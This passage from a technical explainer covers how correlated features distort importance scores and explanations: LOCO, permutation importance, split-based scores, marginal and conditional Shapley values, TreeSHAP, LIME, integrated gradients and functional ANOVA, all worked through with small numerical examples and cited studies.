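With least squares and plenty of data, the full model is A and the best model without X2 is B, so X2 scores 0.19, the difference between their errors. By symmetry, X1 also scores 0.19. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, showed that in linear regression LOCO depends on the squared coefficient and on how much of the feature the other features don't predict. Here the coefficient is 1, so the score is 1 − ρ² = 0.19.

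The two scores add up to 0.38, a tenth of the predictable variance of 3.8. An analyst who removed both features because their scores were small would lose everything the model could predict, and could not have known this from the separate scores. Hooker and Mentch make the same point about single-feature scores in general, and say the most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle features in pairs and retrain.

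LOCO scores also depend on the learning procedure. Suppose the procedure always keeps one feature of a pair and has produced B. Removing X1 and retraining gives a model that uses X2 in place of X1, with the same error of 1.19. Removing X2 leaves B unchanged. Both features therefore score exactly zero, even though they are the only useful features in the data.

### Ten copies of one feature

If an outcome equals a single feature of variance 1 plus noise, that feature's permutation importance is 2 and its LOCO importance is 1. The data could also include nine more columns almost identical to the first, such as readings from ten sensors in the same room. A model that spreads the weight evenly then gives each column a coefficient of 0.1, so each column's permutation importance is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02.

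Each coefficient is a tenth of the original, and the formula squares it, so each score falls to a hundredth of the original. The ten scores add up to only 0.2, but shuffling all ten columns in the same order gives the original score of 2. An unrelated feature with a coefficient of 0.2 would score 0.08 and rank above each of the ten, although their combined effect is five times as large.

LOCO falls to nearly zero for each copy, because the other nine replace it. Split-based scores always sum to 1, so each copy gets about 0.1 in a forest that uses all ten equally. If the model uses only one of the ten columns, as a lasso might, that column has a permutation importance of 2 and the others have zero.

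Dilution shows up in real data when some columns are calculated from others. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, looked at a dataset of seven measurements used to tell three varieties of wheat kernel apart. One of the measurements, compactness, is 4π times the area divided by the square of the perimeter, and the area and perimeter are also in the data. Compactness had a permutation importance close to zero in the forest, although on its own it helps to distinguish the varieties. Dilution can also happen without an exact formula linking the features. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites Bradley Efron's study of gene activity in prostate cancer, in which features could have low scores because different combinations of them led to the same prediction.

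### Does correlation raise or lower permutation importance?

Studies of random forests seem to contradict each other on how correlation affects importance scores. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found that correlated features score much too high. Toloşi and Lengauer (2011) found that the scores shrink as the group of correlated features grows, and Gregorutti and colleagues derived the same result mathematically.

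Most of the conflict disappears once one looks at what each study held fixed. Let X1 and X2 have the same coefficient b. The covariance of either one with the outcome is then b·(1 + ρ), which includes both the feature's own effect and the part it picks up from its partner. If ρ changes, b and the covariance cannot both stay the same. Strobl and colleagues fixed the coefficients. Gregorutti and colleagues fixed each feature's covariance with the outcome, so in their set-up the coefficient has to fall as ρ rises. The formula 2b² gives the following scores for a model that has learned the exact relationship:

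| ρ | Covariance with Y if the coefficient is fixed at 1 | Permutation importance | Coefficient if the covariance with Y is fixed at 0.7 | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The score falls by almost three quarters when the covariance is held fixed but does not change when the coefficient is held fixed, so some of the inflation in forests remains unexplained.

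Gregorutti and colleagues checked their results in the table with forests of 1,000 trees. The scores, averaged over 100 simulations, followed the formula both as the correlation rose and as the number of correlated features grew from 2 to 62 with ρ = 0.5. For a group of p features, the score is 2·(0.7/(1 − ρ + pρ))², which at ρ = 0.5 falls from 0.44 for a pair to 0.001 for 62 features.

They also showed how this can mislead someone choosing features. In one example, two features had a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, while four independent features had a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome. The formula gives each correlated feature a score of 0.27 and each independent feature a score of 0.72, so the two features that predict best on their own rank fifth and sixth. After one of them is removed, the other's score rises to 0.98 and it ranks first. Gregorutti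 and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating the scores after every removal.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect in this set-up. If both features have a covariance of 0.2 with the outcome, the score rises from 0.08 at ρ = 0 to 8 at ρ = −0.9. The features mostly cancel each other out, so the model needs large weights on both, and shuffling either one greatly increases the model's error.

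Correlation can inflate importance scores. Strobl and colleagues used twelve features. The first four had a correlation of 0.9 with one another and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were independent, with coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the last four had no effect. A model that had learned this equation exactly would give each of the first two groups scores of 50, 50, 8 and 0. Over 500 repetitions, the forests gave the correlated features far higher scores than independent features with coefficients of the same size.

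One reason is that the algorithm evaluates each feature by itself when choosing a tree's first split. X4 has a coefficient of 0, but its covariance with the outcome is 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, 2010) used the same design and reported a correlation with the outcome of about 0.78 for X4, compared with −0.36 for X5, which has a coefficient of −5. Splitting on X4 is therefore useful in a tree that has not yet split on X1, X2 or X3. The effect was strongest in forests where only a few features were available at each split, because the better features were then often missing. When eight features were available, the scores were closer to the pattern of the coefficients.

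Nicodemus and colleagues also found that correlated features dominated the first splits, but that the uncorrelated features X5 and X6 appeared slightly more often over all splits in the forest, because the correlated features were competing with one another for later splits. When the researchers set every coefficient to zero, the correlated features scored only about 0.014 more than the others. Correlation by itself therefore does little to inflate a forest's scores. A feature's score rises when it is correlated with others that have an effect in the same direction.

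Whether to call this a bias depends on how the scores are used. In genetics, a high score for a harmless marker can be useful because the marker may sit close to the variant that causes the disease. A journal letter, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, describes the high scores of such features as "not outright wrong", though surprising to anyone who expects the scores to behave like regression coefficients.

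Strobl and colleagues gave a second reason, which has to do with the shuffling. Shuffling a feature breaks its link with the outcome, but it also breaks its link with the other features. The error can rise because of either, and only the first has anything to do with how well the feature predicts the outcome. (Their remedy was to shuffle only among cases with similar values of the correlated features.)

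### Impossible combinations

In the running example, X1 and X2 are rarely far apart. Their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45, and they differ by more than 1.34 in only 0.3% of real cases. After shuffling, the standard deviation is 1.41, and they differ by more than 1.34 in 34% of cases. The model had almost no training data in that region, so its predictions for about a third of the shuffled data are extrapolations.

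Shuffling can create cases that are impossible rather than just rare. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling produces pregnant men. In *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), the data describe flashes of light that cosmic gamma rays produce in the atmosphere. One feature is a density calculated from the flash's brightness, width and length. Shuffling any one of these four columns produces flashes whose density doesn't match their brightness, width and length. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) states formally that its guarantees for permutation importance hold only if the shuffled inputs stay within the region that real data can occupy.

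Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome from ten features with known coefficients and a small amount of noise. Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coefficients were 1 for x1 to x5, 0 for x6, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for x7 to x10. The correlation ρ between x1 and x2 was either 0 or 0.9, and all other pairs were uncorrelated. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, neural networks with 20 hidden units and linear regressions on 2,000 cases each, and averaged the importance ranks over repeated simulations.

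With ρ = 0, all three kinds of model ranked the features in the order of their coefficients. With ρ = 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient, and often above x9, whose coefficient is 20% larger. In a further test, x1 and x2 had coefficients of only 0.8, and the number of cases varied from 100 to 5,000. More data removed the exaggeration of their importance when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

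A smaller simulation shows how extrapolation can make an irrelevant feature look important. The outcome was x1 plus noise, and x2 was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. When shuffling gives a high x2 to a case where both features were low, the outcome should still be low. But the forest has no training cases nearby, so some trees predict from cases where both features are low and others from cases where both are high. Their average falls in between, which raises the error and makes x2 appear important. Neural networks have a different problem. Networks trained on different samples made widely different predictions away from the data, and these arbitrary fluctuations also add to the error.

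Extrapolation explains only part of the inflation, as Hooker and Mentch acknowledge. It explains why x2 gets credit when it is irrelevant, but not why the scores of x1 and x2 both rise when the two have equal effects. For that rise, they point to the stronger combined signal of two features that move together, which leads to more splits on them. This is the same extra variance that raises the split-based score from 1 to 1.9. Their simulations do not show how much of the inflation comes from each source. The linear models also had to predict for unrealistic cases, and they were accurate there only because the true relationship was a straight line.

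They also compared methods on hourly bicycle-hire data with 14 features. Temperature ranked high on the forest's standard permutation importance. It ranked low when they shuffled each feature in turn and trained a new forest on the shuffled data, which suggests that the other features could supply most of what it contributed. An analyst using the standard score to pick a few features might have chosen temperature and left out the year, which ranked higher after retraining.

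Retraining avoids extrapolation because each model predicts only for cases like those it learned from. According to the subtitle of the paper's published version, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, a valid score "requires at least one more model". Others keep the original model and restrict the shuffling, including Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. But methods that avoid extrapolation can still dilute the importance of correlated features. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), shuffling within groups of similar cases estimates the same quantity as LOCO, and so understates strongly correlated features in the same way.

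Altmann's *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features* compares permutation importance with LOCO. The outcome was the sum of four features with equal coefficients plus a little noise, and the correlation (ρ) between X1 and X2 ranged from 0 to 0.99. In a random forest, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair in the top two places once ρ was above 0.5, while LOCO moved it towards the bottom. At ρ = 0.99, leaving out X1 or X2 barely changed the forest's error. With a support vector machine, LOCO at ρ = 0.99 scored the pair about as low as a column of random numbers. In the linear model, permutation importance gave all four features similar scores at every level of correlation. So two standard methods, applied to the same kind of model and the same data, can rank the same pair of features at opposite ends of the list even though all four features have equal coefficients.

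The table shows how correlation affects each score. The third column is for ten near-identical features whose coefficients sum to 1.

| Score | X1 and X2 in the running example | Each of ten near-copies | Effect of correlation on credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-based, single tree | At least 2.30 for the feature split first, at most 1.50 for the other | At least 0.64 for the copy split first | Concentrates |
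| Split-based, forest using the features equally | 1.9 and 1.9 | 0.1 | Inflates if each feature has its own positive effect; dilutes if copies share one effect |
| Permutation, linear model with even weights (A) | 2 and 2 | 0.02 | None if the coefficients stay fixed; dilutes if copies share one effect |
| Permutation, linear model using one feature (B) | 7.22 and 0 | 2 for one copy, 0 for the rest | Concentrates |
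| Permutation, forest or neural network | No simple formula | Falls as the group grows | Often inflates, compared with uncorrelated features that have the same coefficients |
| LOCO, least squares | 0.19 and 0.19 | Nearly 0 | Dilutes, for the group's total as well as for each feature |

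## How do explanations of single predictions divide credit between correlated features?

Someone denied a loan wants an explanation of that one prediction, not of the whole model. Shapley values divide the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction among the features. They come in two versions, which can disagree sharply when features are correlated.

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 for dividing a payoff that players earn together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament of 100 members, where parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. No party can pass a law alone, but any two can. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to arrive always turns a losing vote into a winning one. Each party arrives second in a third of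 the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has far fewer seats.

For a prediction, the features are the players, and the payoff v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in the set S have known values. With M features in total, the Shapley value of feature j is

φ(j) = sum, over all sets S without j, of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ].

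Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before j. Two features have only two orders, so the formula shortens to

φ1 = ½·[v(X1) − v(nothing)] + ½·[v(both) − v(X2)].

The values always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. But the model needs all its inputs to produce an output, and the formula does not specify how to fill in the hidden features, so the analyst has to decide.

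### Two ways to fill in a hidden feature

The marginal version fills in hidden features from randomly chosen cases in the data and averages the model's outputs. If several features are hidden, their values come from the same random case, so they fit with one another but not necessarily with the known features. The conditional version uses only values that tend to occur together with the known ones. If X2 is known to be 1, the conditional version fills in values of X1 centred on 0.9, and the marginal version fills in values centred on 0. (Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".)

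Model B, f = 1.9·X1, predicts 1.9 when both features equal 1, and its average prediction is 0. In the marginal version, revealing X1 raises the expected output from 0 to 1.9, whether or not X2 is already known. Revealing X2 never changes the expected output, so X1 gets a credit of 1.9 and X2 gets 0.

In the conditional version, learning that X2 = 1 raises the expected value of X1 to 0.9, and so the expected output to 1.9 × 0.9 = 1.71. Revealing X1 then adds only 0.19. If X1 is revealed first, it adds 1.9 and X2 adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives X1 a value of (1.9 + 0.19)/2 = 1.045 and X2 a value of (0 + 1.71)/2 = 0.855, which is 45% of the credit, even though the model doesn't use X2.

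The rest of this table comes from applying the same steps to model A, f = X1 + X2, and to a case where the features have opposite values.

| Model | Case (x1, x2) | Version | Expected output, only X1 known | Expected output, only X2 known | Prediction | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1, 1) | Marginal | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | Conditional | 1.9 | 1.71 | 1.9 | 1.045 | 0.855 |
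| A | (1, 1) | Marginal | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A | (1, 1) | Conditional | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (1, −1) | Marginal | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| B | (1, −1) | Conditional | 1.9 | −1.71 | 1.9 | 2.755 | −0.855 |
| A | (1, −1) | Marginal | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A | (1, −1) | Conditional | 1.9 | −1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | −1.9 |

For a linear model with weights b1 and b2, the marginal value of X1 is b1 times the difference between x1 and the average of X1, or b1·x1 if the average is zero. This value does not depend on the correlation between X1 and X2, so a feature that dominates the model also dominates the explanation. If training puts all the weight on X1, X1 gets all the credit, and if a second training run puts the weight on X2 instead, X2 gets the credit.

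Rozenfeld gives the conditional value for the two-feature case as

φ1 = b1·x1 + (ρ/2)·(b2·x1 − b1·x2).

As ρ approaches 1, x1 and x2 become equal and the formula gives each feature half of the total, regardless of how the model divides its weights. At ρ = 0.9, the split for the case (1, 1) is already close to even: model A's features get 1 and 1, and model B's get 1.045 and 0.855. Two models that make nearly the same predictions get nearly the same explanation, but the analyst can learn little from it about which of the two models they have.

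Sharing credit works smoothly only when the features agree. At (1, −1), model A's marginal values are the same as its inputs. Its conditional values are 1.9 and −1.9, because X1 = 1 leads one to expect X2 = 0.9 and an output of 1.9, which the actual X2 then cancels. X1 and X2 differ by 2 or more in only about eight cases in a million, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale in ordinary cases. At (1, 0.2), model A's conditional values are 1.36 and −0.16. X2 counts against the prediction despite its positive weight and above-average value, because 0.2 is lower than one would expect from X1.

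### The argument for the marginal version

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined it with the conditional version. Their general-purpose program, Kernel SHAP, computed the marginal version, which they presented as an approximation that assumes independent features. Some researchers then tried to improve the approximation, while others argued that SHAP should be defined with the marginal version instead.

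In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defended the program. In their simplest example, two yes-or-no features always have the same value, and the model returns the value of the first. When both are 1, the prediction is 1, compared with an average prediction of ½. The conditional version splits this difference of ½ equally between the two features, so the feature that the model ignores gets ¼.

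Their main argument is that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. Income and savings may be correlated among real people, but an analyst can change the income entered into the model without changing the savings. The marginal version computes the average output after such a change, so the analyst needs no theory of how the features influence one another.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reached a similar conclusion about the conditional version with a different argument. People often justify Shapley values by a theorem that they are the only way to divide credit that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. Under one of these, the dummy condition, a player who never changes the payoff gets no credit. But the theorem applies to the payoff v, and the conditional payoff depends on the data as well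 as the model. A feature that has no effect on the model's output can therefore change v and get credit without violating the condition.

A lasso trained to predict the progress of diabetes in 442 patients used three of the ten features, but the conditional version of the explanation method gave non-zero values to the other seven as well. Such a value could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a model uses a feature banned by law.

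In another of their examples, the model is f = 100·x + y, and three combinations of x and y are equally likely: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). When x = 1, the conditional value of y is about 16 if y = 0 and about −8 if y = 1. Raising y raises the prediction but lowers y's conditional value, because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1 and so gets credit for indicating that x is 1. Someone who read these values as effects would get the sign of y's effect wrong.

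### The argument for the conditional version

To explain the prediction at (1, 1), the marginal version also uses the model's output at points such as (1, −1), so it relies on unrealistic cases, as permutation importance does.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, modified Kernel SHAP to account for dependence between features. In a test with ten skewed, correlated features, the original Kernel SHAP had an average error of 1.182, and their best method had an average error of 0.199. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, the original did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation between features (ρ) was above 0.05.

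These figures don't settle the dispute, because Aas and colleagues measured error against the exact conditional values. Janzing and colleagues measured it against the marginal values, which in a linear model are the weight times the feature's distance from its average. They ran 1,000 tests on linear models of smartphone sensor data and counted any departure from those values as an error. Each group's simulations therefore show that its method computes the quantity the group had already chosen.

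Aas and colleagues also compared their method with the original Kernel SHAP on a boosted-tree model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank accounts, which they sorted into twelve groups of related features. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk the most according to their method and lowered it the most according to Kernel SHAP.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested both definitions on data where the correct answer was known without assuming either one. They generated cases with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden on-off switch. In 1% of the cases, called outliers, the first five readings followed the opposite setting. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five readings the five largest values. The marginal version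 failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version made far fewer mistakes.

The marginal version failed because mixing readings from two cases can break the pattern and create outliers where there were none. This failure is strong evidence about models whose task depends on how features fit together, but weaker evidence about a model such as A, which adds up separate effects and gives sensible outputs for unusual combinations.

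Frye and colleagues also showed that a developer can hide a feature from the marginal version. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to the person's sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for over 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. Its marginal score for sex was zero, while its conditional scores hardly changed.

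The marginal score of zero correctly reflects that changing only the entry for sex would hardly move the new network's output. But the network still treats men and women almost exactly as the old one did, through features correlated with sex, so an auditor would be wrong to take the zero as a sign of equal treatment. The auditor could detect the difference in treatment from the conditional score, but could not tell from it whether the network used sex itself or only the correlated features.

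### Can the purpose settle the choice?

Chen and colleagues, who recommend choosing by purpose, tested their loan example on records from LendingClub, an online lender. They trained a model of default risk, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model the marginal value is exactly the change in the output when one feature moves to its average and the others stay fixed. The experiment therefore illustrates a use for marginal values, but it isn't independent evidence that they are better.

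They also found a use for giving credit to features that a model does not use. They used a linear model to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the features to explain, the conditional version gave it a share of the credit, and the other features' shares shrank. They suggest that the conditional version could similarly reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out.

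Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, compare two risk models, one for a court and one for a hospital, that each use only one of two correlated features. The court's model uses a previous offence but not race, and a defendant is entitled to hear that race played no part in the formula. The hospital's model uses a high heart rate but not obesity, and a patient may benefit from learning that obesity matters through its link with heart rate.

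One proposal splits each conditional value into a direct part and an indirect part that comes through correlated features. For model B at (1, 1), X1's 1.045 is all direct and X2's 0.855 is all indirect, which shows that the model doesn't use X2. X1's direct part is still smaller than its marginal value of 1.9, because it depends on what is already known from X2.

The hospital example depends on an assumption about causes. The advice to lose weight is useful if obesity raises the heart rate, but the conditional version would give obesity the same credit if the influence ran the other way. Rozenfeld makes this his main objection. In the order that reveals X1 first, model B's credit is 1.9 and 0, which suits a world where X1 drives X2. In the other order it is 0.19 and 1.71, which suits a world where X2 drives X1. The conditional version averages the two, although at most one of them can be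 true, and he concludes that analysts should prefer the marginal version. The objection is decisive if the reader wants to know what would happen after a change. It has less force if the reader only wants to know which values make the prediction easier to guess. (Asymmetric and causal Shapley values use knowledge about causes to choose or adjust the calculation.)

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, reject both versions for most uses and call the choice between them a catch-22. They object that the marginal version relies on invented cases, and cite an attack in which a discriminatory model behaves fairly on Kernel SHAP's artificial inputs but unfairly on real people. The conditional version, they argue, needs a separate model of how all the features depend on one another, and its results change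 when someone adds a redundant column.

That change can be large, as in Model B. If we add X3, an exact copy of X2, and explain the prediction at (1, 1) again, X1 comes first in only a third of the orders. It adds 1.9 in those orders and 0.19 in the rest, so its conditional value falls from 1.045 to 0.76, while X2 and X3 get 0.57 each. With ten identical columns in place of X2, X1 gets only 0.35 of the 1.9, although it is still the only feature that the model uses. The marginal values would remain 1.9 for X1 and 0 for the rest. The conditional version therefore removes the dominance that comes from training, but it can give most of the credit to a group of near-copies simply because there are many of them.

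Choosing a version by purpose therefore works only if the purpose is precise. The marginal version suits questions about how the model's output responds to its inputs, as long as the model gives sensible outputs for unusual combinations of feature values. The conditional version suits questions about which values carry information about the prediction, as long as the features to list are chosen deliberately. Neither version shows the loan applicant what would happen if a change in income also changed their savings.

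The debate over when to use marginal or conditional Shapley values continues, and the labels can be confusing. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the question as unresolved. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls it "a source of controversy", but it cites Aas and colleagues and Frye and colleagues as supporting the marginal version and Sundararajan and Najmi as supporting the conditional one, when each argued for the other version.

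### The two modes of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP quickly computes Shapley values for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. Its interventional mode fills in hidden features from a set of background cases and computes the marginal Shapley values for that set. Its path-dependent mode needs no background cases. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that fits the case being explained. At a split on a hidden feature, it follows both branches and weights the results by the number of training cases that went each way.

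A small tree shows that the path-dependent mode is neither conditional nor marginal, although *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) labels it "observational" and Kumar and colleagues also class it as conditional. Suppose X1 and X2 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and match in 90% of cases. The tree splits on X1 first, then on X2 in each branch, and returns X1 + X2. For the case (1, 1), the prediction is 2, and the average prediction is 1.

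If only X1 is known, the program takes the branch X1 = 1. In that branch, 90% of the training cases have X2 = 1, so the expected output is 1.9, the same as in the conditional version. If only X2 is known, the program takes both top branches with equal weight and follows X2 = 1 in each. The expected output is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, the same as in the marginal version. X1's value is then ½·(1.9 − 1) + ½·(2 − 1.5) = 0.70, and X2's is 0.30.

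| Method | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Conditional | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on X1 first | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on X2 first | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Both definitions give the features equal credit, as the example's symmetry suggests. The path-dependent mode gives the feature that the tree splits on first more than twice as much credit as the other. A tree that makes the same two splits in the opposite order makes identical predictions for every input, but the credit is swapped between the features. In a large ensemble these differences can average out, but only if the trees vary in which feature they split on first.

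Other evidence fits this calculation. Frye and colleagues found that path-dependent TreeSHAP roughly tracked the marginal version on a random forest but gave more credit to the most predictive feature, which they attributed to early splits. Kumar and colleagues note that path-dependent TreeSHAP gives no credit to features that the trees don't use, unlike a true conditional method. In Aas and colleagues' test with ten skewed features, TreeSHAP's error against the conditional values was 1.181, practically the same as Kernel SHAP's. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, Lundberg explained in an email that the path-dependent mode assumes features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". This distribution includes only the dependence reflected in the tree's splits.

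### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME generates artificial cases around the one being explained, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. Aas and colleagues point out that LIME and Shapley values explain slightly different things. If a model predicts the chance that a certain driver will crash, Shapley values explain how that chance differs from the average for all drivers, while LIME compares it with the average for similar drivers.

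If the model is linear, LIME can recover its weights, 1 and 1 for A or 1.9 and 0 for B, so the explanation shows any dominance already in the model. If the model is curved, the straight-line fit leaves errors that act like noise. When the artificial cases keep a correlation of 0.9 between X1 and X2, the difference between the two fitted weights is about 3.2 times as uncertain as it would be for uncorrelated features (1/√(1 − 0.9)). Drawing a new random set of cases can then move much of the credit from one feature to the other, even though the model and the prediction are the same. Drawing each feature independently avoids this problem but brings back the unrealistic combinations.

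Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks and other smooth models, compares the case x with a chosen baseline x′, such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line from x′ to x and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature on the way:

IG(j) = (xj − x′j) × (average slope of f with respect to feature j along the line).

For a linear model, the slope is the weight. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions for model B at (1, 1) are 1.9 and 0, the same as the marginal Shapley values. The correlation again has no effect. The points on the straight line from the baseline to the input can be more realistic than the mixtures that Shapley values require, since the line passes through (0.5, 0.5) and avoids (1, 0). Sundararajan and Najmi note that the points between a black image and a photograph are dimmer versions of the photograph rather than patchworks of black and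 original pixels.

### From single predictions to a global ranking

Many global SHAP charts rank features by the average size of their local values, ignoring sign, as Chen and colleagues did with their genes. Ranking by signed averages would be useless for a linear model, because each feature's marginal values average exactly zero. The average sizes in the running example are as follows.

| Model | Version | X1 | X2 |
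|---|---|---|---|
| A | Marginal | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A | Conditional | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B | Marginal | 1.52 | 0 |
| B | Conditional | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The global chart depends on whether the values for single predictions are marginal or conditional. For model B, a marginal chart has one bar, and a conditional chart has two bars of fairly similar length. Near-copies dilute the average marginal value less than they dilute permutation importance. If a model uses ten nearly identical sensors equally, each one's average marginal value is a tenth of what a single sensor would get, while its permutation importance is a hundredth.

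Ignoring the signs of feature contributions hides cancellation. If a model computes X1 − X2 and the features have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, each feature's contribution has an average absolute value of 0.80, but their combined contribution has an average absolute value of 0.36 because the two nearly cancel out in most cases. Adding the two features' averages would overestimate the pair's influence more than fourfold.

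Frye and colleagues average each feature's signed contributions to the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The total then measures accuracy, and each feature's share should show how much it adds. In a model that predicted the age group of abalone, a kind of sea snail, the marginal version gave one of eight closely related measurements a large negative share, which, taken literally, would mean that the measurement made the model worse. With the conditional version, the shares stayed positive.

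An average also hides how a feature's influence varies between cases. Suppose a model adds £1,000 to the predicted cost of treatment for the 1% of patients who have a rare condition, and £30 for the half who are over sixty. The marginal value of the condition is £990 for patients who have it and −£10 for everyone else, so its average size is £19.80. The value of age is £15 or −£15, so its average size is £15. A global chart that ranks features by average size therefore puts the condition first, even though age has the larger value for 99% of patients.

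The same can happen without rare features. Suppose a model is 1.9·X1 + X3, where X3 is independent and has variance 1. X1's average absolute attribution is nearly twice X3's, but X3 has the larger absolute attribution in 31% of cases, mostly those in which X1 is close to its mean. The global ranking can be an even poorer guide to a particular case when the model also uses features differently for different groups of people. Aas and colleagues give this limitation as a reason for explaining predictions one by one.

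When features are correlated, models are easiest to tell apart in cases where the features disagree, but these cases have little influence on the averages. X1 and X2 differ by 0.8 or more in about 7% of cases. At (0.2, 1), for example, model A predicts 1.2, of which X2 accounts for 1.0. Model B predicts 0.38 and gives X2 no marginal credit. For this person, X1 contributes little to the prediction, although it is at the top of B's global chart. X2, which the chart leaves out, is the main reason the outcome is likely to be higher than B predicts.

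## What counts as an interaction when the inputs are correlated?

Shapley values divide the whole prediction among individual features, including any part that two features produce only in combination. Interaction scores are meant to measure that part separately. Computing them requires a rule for how much of the model's output the features' separate effects can account for. The standard rule works only when the features are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others.

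### Functional ANOVA with independent inputs

Without a rule for separating joint effects from individual ones, the same model can appear to have different interactions. For example, x1·x2 seems to have only a joint effect, but it equals (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) + x1 + x2 − 1, in which each feature also seems to have an effect of its own. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) gives similar examples.

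Functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance") removes this freedom. It splits a function of two features into

f(x1, x2) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2).

The constant f0 is the average output. The single-feature effect f1(x1) is the average output among cases with X1 = x1, minus f0, and f2 is the same for X2. The pair term f12 is whatever remains. With more features, the term for a group S is

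fS = sum, over all subsets T of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × (average output given the features in T),

which subtracts the terms of all smaller groups from the group's own average.

When the inputs are independent, every term averages to zero over each of its features. Averaging the whole function over X2 leaves only f0 + f1, so every split with this property has the same f1. The terms are therefore unique. They are also uncorrelated, so their variances add to the variance of the output. For example, if X1 and X2 are independent standard normals and f = X1 + X2 + X1·X2, the three terms each have variance 1, and the interaction accounts for a third of the total.

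The split also shows that some interactions are more alike than they look. If a model takes two fair coin flips and returns 1 only when both land heads, the pair term is +0.25 when the coins match and −0.25 when they differ. If the model instead returns 1 when at least one coin lands heads, the pair term's signs swap and the constant changes, but the single-feature effects stay the same. Lengerich and colleagues use this example to argue that "and" and "or" are not distinct kinds of interaction, because both combine single-feature effects with the same match-or-differ pattern.

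### Shared information that looks like an interaction

Now apply the same formula to model A, f = X1 + X2, with ρ = 0.9. If X1 = x1, the average of X2 is 0.9·x1, so f1 = 1.9·x1. By symmetry, f2 = 1.9·x2. The pair term has to make up the difference:

f12 = x1 + x2 − 1.9·x1 − 1.9·x2 = −0.9·(x1 + x2).

At (1, 1) the interaction term is −1.8, although model A only adds two numbers. Learning that X1 = 1 raises the expected output by 1.9, and so does learning that X2 = 1, but learning both raises it by only 2. The −1.8 corrects for counting the shared information twice.

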